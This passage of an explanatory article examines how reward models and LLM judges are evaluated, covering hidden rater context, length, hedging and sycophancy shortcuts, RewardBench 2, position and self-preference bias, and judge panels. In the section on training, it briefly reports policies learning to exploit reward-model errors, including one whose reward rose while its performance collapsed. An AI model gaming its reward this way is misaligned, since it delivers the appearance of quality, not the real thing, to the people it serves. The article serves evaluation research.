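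If everyone chooses the response they score higher, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The reward model learns the same gap for a factual question whose one correct answer is so hard to check that only 60% of raters choose it. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores which kind of disagreement produced the gap. Checking the facts would settle the factual question, but the better response to the first question depends on who is asking.

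The score also leaves out how strongly raters prefer one response over the other. The brevity-minded raters rated B one point higher than A, while the accuracy-minded raters rated A only half a point higher than B. Across all raters, B averages 3.84 and A averages 3.74. The reward model still ranks A higher because the comparisons used to train it record only which response each rater preferred.

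*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's priorities. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of raters who would prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

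This rule can reverse the ranking of A and B when another response joins the data. Suppose C is a slightly wordier version of B, with an accuracy of 3 and a brevity of 4. The accuracy-minded raters rank the three A, B, C, and the brevity-minded raters rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the trained model scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B, when 60% actually prefer A. Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the data are limited and one network has to fit every prompt, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

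Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

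### Length and other shortcuts

Preference data record which response raters preferred, but not why. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, note that many public datasets don't document the criteria raters used. Training teaches the reward model to use any feature that helps predict their choice. If raters tend to choose longer answers because they are more complete, the model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, even when they aren't more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among those chosen, and that raters systematically favor sycophantic answers, meaning ones that flatter or agree with the user.

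Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for such shortcuts. For each school maths problem in a set, they took an incorrect answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then had an LLM pad the correct answer to about 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length. It usually picked the correct answer once that answer was padded, so testing it only on padded answers would have overstated its ability to judge maths.

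Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to rank the incorrect answer first when the correct one was padded. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers. The average score from the paper's own model barely changed with length, which suggests that the model doesn't use length as a shortcut but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

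Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they hedged the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' 2023 study also favoured assertive answers, so reward models may learn this preference from people. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, a shortcut that has less to do with raters.

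A user who notices such a bias can't remove it from the score, but can add a request such as "keep it short" to the prompt. This has some effect because the prompt is part of the reward model's input. Zhou and Li (2026) measured the size of this effect in *RMGAP*. They had LLMs write four answers to the same question in different styles, and then four versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the answers. In one version of a question about armed robbery, the user asks for a precise legal definition, and in another, for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

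The best-performing scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the suitable answer above a given rival 70% of the time (chance is 50%) and above all three rivals 49% of the time (chance is 25%). Some of the errors may be debatable, since LLMs wrote the material and Zhou and Li inspected only a fifth of it by hand, but a developer could still hardly rely on the prompt to set the standard for judging answers.

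Retraining on new preferences is more dependable, but the results depended heavily on the data when Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of their two collections. The model trained on the larger collection picked the factually accurate answer 75.4% of the time and the on-topic answer 76.2% of the time. For the model trained on the smaller collection, the figures were 62.5% and 92.3%.

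But new data don't always fix the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. This weakened the link between length and score, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that suppressing one shortcut can push a policy toward correlated ones, particularly sycophancy and a confident tone. Yu and colleagues instead propose training reward models that take a written standard as input along with each request.

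### How RewardBench 2 tests reward models

A benchmark for reward models consists of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), paired one chosen response with one rejected response. For its successor, Malik and colleagues made the task harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Models that lead the original benchmark score at least 20 points lower on the new one.

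| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should score highest | How the builders settled the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The accurate answer | GPT-4o and Claude had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote among LLM solutions, then a manual check |
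| Safety | 450 | The appropriate refusal or reply | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The on-topic answer | LLMs answered altered prompts to produce the wrong answers |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, by similar amounts | People wrote and checked the items |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This tests a known weakness of Bradley-Terry training. The formula has no outcome for "equally good", so every training pair needs a winner (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

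Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the published results with 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. So a specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat leading general models of early 2025, though today's LLMs may well do better. A year later, the Skywork model was still the best scalar model compared in *Skill-RM* (2026).

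Skywork's strengths reflect its training data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared it with an LLM judge that uses learned rubrics. Skywork scored much higher on safety (96.7% against 72.4%), for which its training data included a dedicated set of preferences, but much lower on precise instructions (64.1% against 81.9%).

Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether style misleads a reward model. In its hard section, the incorrect response is the longer or better-formatted one. Results collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) show rapid progress. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy section and 42.1% on the hard one, which is worse than guessing. A newer one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6% and 93.5%. Given enough data, developers can therefore largely remove a known shortcut. But Fein and colleagues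 found biases even in the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers use reward models to select answers and to train policies. Selection usually means best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers to each question on maths, coding, facts and other subjects. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers. However, a fairly weak model wrote these answers. The researchers had tried stronger models, but most of those models' answers were correct, so it made little difference which one was selected. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for developers who work with stronger models.

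It is much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
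| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models but was no help in choosing among the decent ones. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, barely changed the policy's performance, although it was the best of the 17 at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a leading reward model's training recipe on a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the leading reward model itself.

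Other studies also find only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between its benchmark's ranking of reward models and their ranking after training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. These coefficients are consistent with a comparison of just six models, in which case the advantage could easily be luck.

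Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation. Benchmarks count every misranked pair equally, but the effect of an error on training depends on the policy. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes hardly matters, because training rarely encounters it. An error can even help, as it did in one of their simulations, where the correct reward was 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for all others. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, so training with the correct rewards made it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

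They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count an error if the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training moves the policy away from those responses anyway. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They used another reward model to measure true quality, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

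Reward models that write out their judgments can also have this problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two such models with similar benchmark results. One produced a policy that kept improving, while the other produced a policy whose performance collapsed even as its reward rose. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, and a benchmark's fixed set of responses may not include the ones the policy learns to produce. Ruling out bad reward models with a benchmark takes little compute, but choosing among the rest requires a trial run with the actual policy.

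### What scalar models do well, and what extra outputs recover

The main argument for scalar reward models is that they are fast. An 8-billion-parameter model can score the more than 7,000 responses in RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes, or roughly 15 per second. Training one takes 64 GPU hours for each pass through the data. At $3 per GPU hour, a pass would cost less than $200, so collecting the preferences is usually the expensive part of changing the standard.

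Scalar models can also learn from people who can't explain their choices. In Lin and colleagues' study, experts wrote down their criteria, but these mostly failed to improve predictions of the experts' scores. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, an LLM judge without a rubric averaged 87.0% on three benchmarks, one that wrote its own rubrics averaged 78.5%, and the Skywork model averaged 90.3%. Bad criteria can evidently be worse than none, although these benchmarks mostly test broad preferences that a general impression captures well.

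One way to recover some of the hidden information while keeping the speed is to give the model a separate output for each attribute. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, which scores attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. In the earlier example, such a model could show that A is more accurate and B is briefer. Its owner could then replace the learned weights with 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for brevity to suit users who prefer short answers. But adding an attribute takes new ratings and more training. Each output can also rely on shortcuts. If the raters who judged correctness were swayed by length, the correctness score will be too.

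Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The data didn't label which goal applied to which pair, yet the model's ranges showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with wide ranges made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Predicting a range needn't reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the distributional model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7%, against 75.8% for a Skywork model of the same size and family.

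A wide range shows that raters would probably disagree, but not why. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random error as another form of hidden context, so careless raters and raters with different priorities can produce the same range. The mix of raters also stays fixed, so if low-income students made up a fifth of the raters, they still make up a fifth of the distribution.

Interpretability methods look for a shortcut inside the network. Fein and colleagues collected the hidden states for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents padding. They then removed this direction from the hidden state h of every response before the last layer computed the score. Because that layer is linear, with weights w, the correction amounts to a subtraction:

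corrected score = original score − (p·h)(w·p)

Here p·h measures how strongly the network represents the response as padded, and w·p measures how much the score depends on padding. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining. It reduced biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the hedging correction, the models scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged version on questions they had ranked correctly, and below it on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

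The method didn't work well against sycophancy or the preference for particular models' writing styles, probably because no single direction represents either. It also requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a hosted reward model don't have, and someone has to suspect a shortcut before collecting examples of it. The method can stop a reward model from rewarding padding, but it can't make the model apply a criterion it never learned, such as whether an answer suits a ten-year-old.

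## Setting up an LLM judge and finding its errors

A developer can ask an LLM judge in one sentence whether an answer suits a ten-year-old, without collecting preferences or training anything. This flexibility has made LLM judges popular. It also makes them easy to set up badly, because a judge returns a fluent verdict even when it lacks the information it needs.

### MT-Bench

LLM judging became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human judgment. The paper's test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

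Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

These percentages leave out ties and pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. That removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. When Zheng and colleagues counted these cases as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time; guessing among three outcomes would give 33%. GPT-4 still matched people about as well as they matched each other, but both rates were much lower than the better-known figures. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the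 time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better.

The paper also found that judges favoured answers shown in a particular position, longer answers and possibly their own answers, and that they graded maths poorly.

### Comparing, scoring and reasoning

A judge can compare two answers or score each one directly. Comparing every pair of ten models on 80 questions, in both orders, takes 45 × 80 × 2 = 7,200 verdicts, while scoring takes 10 × 80 = 800. But on MT-Bench, GPT-4 produced more ties when scoring than when comparing. When neither format gave a tie, GPT-4 picked the same winner in both 97% of the time.

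Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried both direct scoring and pairwise comparison on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easier set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and comparisons agreed on 68.5% of the easier pairs but only 32.5% of the harder ones. GPT-5-Chat was somewhat more consistent, at 77.7% and 41.5%. Many of the mismatches are probably tied scores, since similar answers get the same mark on a coarse scale. Direct scoring therefore suits tracking many models over time, as long as the judge stays the same, while comparison suits choosing between two models of similar quality.

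The developer also decides whether the judge should reason in writing before giving its verdict. This helped with maths. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten maths problems, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only six when they told it to solve the problem first.

In other studies, written reasoning helped little or not at all. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found no consistent gain from it across 20 sets of human judgments. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had LLMs label 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. Reasoning lowered the average accuracy of each of the four models they tried it on by 0.4 to 1.7 points, which could be chance. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became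 somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning settings.

Reasoning seems worth the extra computation when the verdict depends on something the judge can work out, such as a sum. A written explanation also gives the developer something to check, but it doesn't always match the verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of their tests because its reasoning was often inconsistent with its score.

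### Order of the answers

To detect position bias, a developer shows the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counts the verdicts that don't match. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of them. Claude v1 was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%. Feng and colleagues' results for newer judges show how much depends on the similarity of the answers:

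| Judge | Mismatches, answers from six models | Mismatches, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

On similar answers, GPT-4o-mini was no more consistent than a judge that chose at random and never called a tie, which would produce mismatches on 50% of pairs. The human figures overstate how often one person would change their mind, because a different person judged each order.

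Mismatches come from random noise as well as position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) isolates the bias by showing each pair in both orders and measuring how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. Across 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mismatches on the harder pairs are therefore probably mostly random noise on close comparisons, although the two studies used different questions. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points, so a developer can't assume that models from the same family have similar position bias.

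The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, regardless of the order, in 794 cases, and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 cases to 27. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction measured on one task could therefore worsen results on another.

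In direct scoring, where the judge scores one answer at a time, the order of the items in the rubric can affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the items changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias. The paper suggests shuffling the items.

For comparisons, Zheng and colleagues suggest either running both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts conflict, or assigning the order at random and relying on a large number of pairs. Both methods stop position bias from helping one model, but neither recovers the information lost on the affected pairs. Suppose model A really gives the better answer to 60% of prompts. The judge picks correctly on 56% of pairs and goes by position on the other 44%, about GPT-5-Chat's mismatch rate on similar answers. With random order, A's win rate is:

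0.56 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.556

A's lead over an even score shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so detecting it takes about three times as many comparisons. The smaller lead hardly matters when one model is much better than the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a Flash model with a Flash-Lite one, and the same model won all ten runs in either order.

Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. This reduced the mismatches by 16%, which suggests that some of them arise because judges change their standard from one pair to the next.

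### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that tends to choose them isn't necessarily biased. A test for length bias should add length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

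GPT-4's good result on repeated lists doesn't show that later judges ignore length, because subtler padding is harder to spot. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it tested. The exception was a Skywork model, and the paper suggests that differences in training may explain this.

A developer can correct for length statistically by estimating how much a difference in length affects the judge's verdicts, then calculating what the win rate would be for answers of equal length. But this correction also removes credit that longer answers earned by covering more, and some reward model developers seem to have overcorrected in a similar way. A developer who knows how long the answers should be can avoid the problem by stating a length limit and having a program enforce it.

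### A judge's own text

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested self-preference by having eight LLMs answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Every judge favoured its own answers, including two Qwen models whose answers the panel ranked last. Explicit knowledge of which model wrote each answer did not explain the effect, so hiding the models' names is unlikely to remove it.

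Self-preference is hard to separate from poor judgment. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may prefer its own solution because it makes the same mistake when judging. It would then also prefer another model's answer with that mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, this baseline removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Some of the effect in the medical study may also come from poor judgment, but the MMLU result suggests that real self-preference exists.

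One proposed cause is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find highly predictable, which includes their own. If that is right, they should also favour text from similar models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this. The evidence is not always strong. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, reports a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models, but 12 coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

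The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a different family than the models being tested. This removes the most direct form of the bias, but models from different companies may still write similarly. A developer comparing all the leading models may also have no unrelated judge left.

### Wording and repeats

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the developer phrases the instructions. The developer can test this by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and counting the verdicts that change. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested larger differences between prompts. They paired 37 models with five types of prompt and found that the most effective type depended heavily on the model. A developer who switches to another judge may therefore need a different prompt.

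The remedy is to try several prompts on labelled examples and keep the best one, but small samples make this unreliable. Two of Biskupski and Kleber's eight datasets have 50 items each, and on 50 items an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. The chosen prompt may have scored highest by chance, so the developer should measure its accuracy again on new examples.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to 0. Developers often use this setting and assume that it makes the judge repeatable, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that verdicts on individual items still changed between runs, although the overall winner did not. Running the judge several times and taking the average or majority verdict reduces this noise, but not bias.

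An LLM judge can have a large bias even when its scores barely change between runs. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of them the same score all three times. But its scores correlated weakly (0.275) with the average of nine people's scores, and were 23 points higher on average. The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the difference. The judge was a small, old model scoring answers from an even weaker one, so stronger judges may do better.

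### Panels and debates

A panel combines verdicts from several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 80%.

Adding a different judge usually provides more information than running the same one again. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges from several model families score emotional-support conversations. The variation between judges was about 15 times the variation between two runs of one judge.

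Panels of judges have brought modest gains in consistency. Feng and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with two other strong models, and the panel's mismatch rate on similar answers was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A panel of three weaker models lowered the rate from 41.5% to 40.0%. When Dev and colleagues tested judges on records of AI agents at work, their best three-judge combination was no more accurate than the best single judge.

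Panels are more useful for diluting a bias that only one judge has. In the medical study, averaging all eight rankings would reduce a self-preference of 1.22 positions to about 0.15. Each of the eight models would also get a similar boost from its own ranking, so the boosts would partly cancel out. But a ninth model that wasn't on the panel would be at a slight disadvantage.

LLM judges can also discuss a case before deciding. Feng and colleagues tested a debate method in which copies of one model play different roles, such as critic and scientist. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the mismatch rate on the easier pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%, and changing the number of rounds or the roles didn't fix this. With debate, a larger Qwen model also did worse on the easier pairs but better on the harder ones.

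Tseng and colleagues had more success when they showed three different models each other's labels and reasons and had them label the item again, for up to two rounds. This was more accurate than a majority vote on the initial labels. Using different models may have helped, since copies of one model would add little new information. But agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between judges working separately. The three models ended up agreeing almost perfectly but still made mistakes, and one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label even when the others were right.

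### Grading answers the judge could not produce

Judging an answer is sometimes easier than writing it. For example, checking that a poem avoids the letter "u" takes less skill than writing such a poem. But to judge an answer to a tax law question, a judge must either know the law or have access to it.

In 2024, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues tested this limit with *JudgeBench* (not to be confused with Bavaresco and colleagues' JUDGE-BENCH). JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o, then a leading model, did only slightly better than guessing. In 2025, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals check the correctness of LLM answers for *No Free Labels*. Judges without a reference answer agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves.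 Giving the judges references written by experts largely solved the problem.

Today's models can answer many questions that those judges couldn't, so the limit now affects harder questions. Better instructions don't remove this limit. Huang and colleagues rewrote a criterion so that judges could count specific features instead of forming an impression, which cut disagreement among strong judges by 85% but barely changed the scores of a small Qwen model. On one of Tseng and colleagues' legal tasks, four LLMs given the experts' full guidelines labelled only 43% to 47% of items correctly.

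A judge can also fail on a question it can answer. GPT-4 could solve at least some of the maths problems on which it had accepted wrong answers, but the answers it was judging misled it. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write its own solution without seeing those answers, then gave it that solution as a reference. Its failures fell from 14 of 20 to three. This takes only an extra call to the model, but if the judge can't solve the problem, the reference has to come from another source.

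### What the judge is shown

Sometimes the information a judge is missing is in a document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from an assistant that looks up web passages before it replies. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

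The researchers kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied the other information it received. In one test, judges had to decide whether a source document supported each claim. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they caught and the share of supported claims they accepted, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

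An LLM judge needs the source text to check claims against it. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full text. With a plausible but wrong document of the same length, the judge did worse than with no document, and false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

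Reference answers helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer but hurt it on news summaries. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain, probably because the judge treated any difference from the reference as a mistake, even though an article can have many good summaries. So a developer should supply a reference answer when only one answer is right, and the source material when many answers would be acceptable.

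A small model may be enough to check text against a source. Kumar and colleagues used one trained only to decide whether one statement follows from another. It found about as many errors as the LLM judge (92.7% against 91.5%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source.

A judge that lacks information does more damage when another model acts on its verdicts. In a task with rules that a program could check, such as a word limit, a model's answers initially satisfied 84% of the rules. After the model revised them using complaints from a judge that wasn't given the rules, they satisfied 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they satisfied 87%.

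The authors work for a company, and the paper is a preprint. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested were met, so the results deserve more weight than the theory behind them. In several experiments, an LLM decided whether a complaint matched an error that people had marked. The tests with the source document and the rules don't have this weakness, because they rely on human labels and a program.

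### Where judges do well

JUDGE-BENCH shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the task. Bavaresco and colleagues collected more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets with human judgments and had 11 models judge them, mostly with the same instructions the human raters had received. For some datasets, they also estimated how well one rater matched the combined verdict of all the raters. The table gives kappa for article support and conversation safety, and rank correlations for the other tasks.

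| What GPT-4o judged | Agreement with people | One person's agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Whether the article supports a summary | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations (2020) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On the first three tasks, GPT-4o was about as good a substitute for the group as a single person. It also did well at deciding which of two answers followed an instruction, with a kappa of 0.84, though this fell to 0.58 when the wrong answer was designed to look appealing. On safety, its agreement was worse than chance. Models often refused to give a verdict on sensitive material, and the researchers replaced invalid responses with random ones. Random responses would pull agreement towards zero but not below it, so GPT-4o must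 have tended towards the opposite verdict on the items it did judge.

All the models matched non-experts better than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as LLMs do. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better on many of the tasks. Biskupski and Kleber also found that GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with human labels on basic checks, such as whether an answer promotes illegal activity. But one person supplied all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with them.

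Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim for emotional support, where people disagree a great deal about quality. They report that LLM judges agree with one another at or above the human level. Individual judges reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.63, and a panel of five reached 0.84, while they put the ceiling for human raters at about 0.45. The panel's figure isn't a fair comparison with single people, because averaging raises agreement in a predictable way. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

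R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For five people with r = 0.45, this gives 0.80, close to the panel's 0.84. Comparing single judges with single people is therefore more informative, and most of the judges have a modest advantage.

It also reflects only how much the judges agree with each other. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with people's self-ratings of real conversations, and at only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to self-ratings clustering at the top of the scale, and argue that human ratings in this field are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. They may be right, but LLMs trained on similar text could agree for reasons unrelated to good emotional support.

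### A stress test for judges

The Judge Reliability Harness is a free program from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that runs many of these checks on a developer's own judge. It has an LLM rewrite answers with known verdicts. Some changes, such as paraphrasing or adding blank lines, should leave the verdict unchanged. Others, such as making a harmless answer break the rules, should reverse it. People can review the rewrites before they go to the judge. The harness then reports how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

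Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS tests resistance to misuse that threatens public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE contains school essays marked from 1 to 6. The table shows the four judges' average accuracy.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
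| Layout, three variants | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Lengthened | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than paraphrasing does. That holds for HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing has the larger effect. The row for repeated answers shows how often the judges are wrong when nothing has changed. On PERSUADE they gave the expected mark to only 38% of unchanged essays, so a 43% result for lengthened ones is no evidence of length bias. On FORTRESS, accuracy fell when answers became longer, but it also fell to 73% when they became shorter, so the judges may have been reacting to the rewriting more than to the length.

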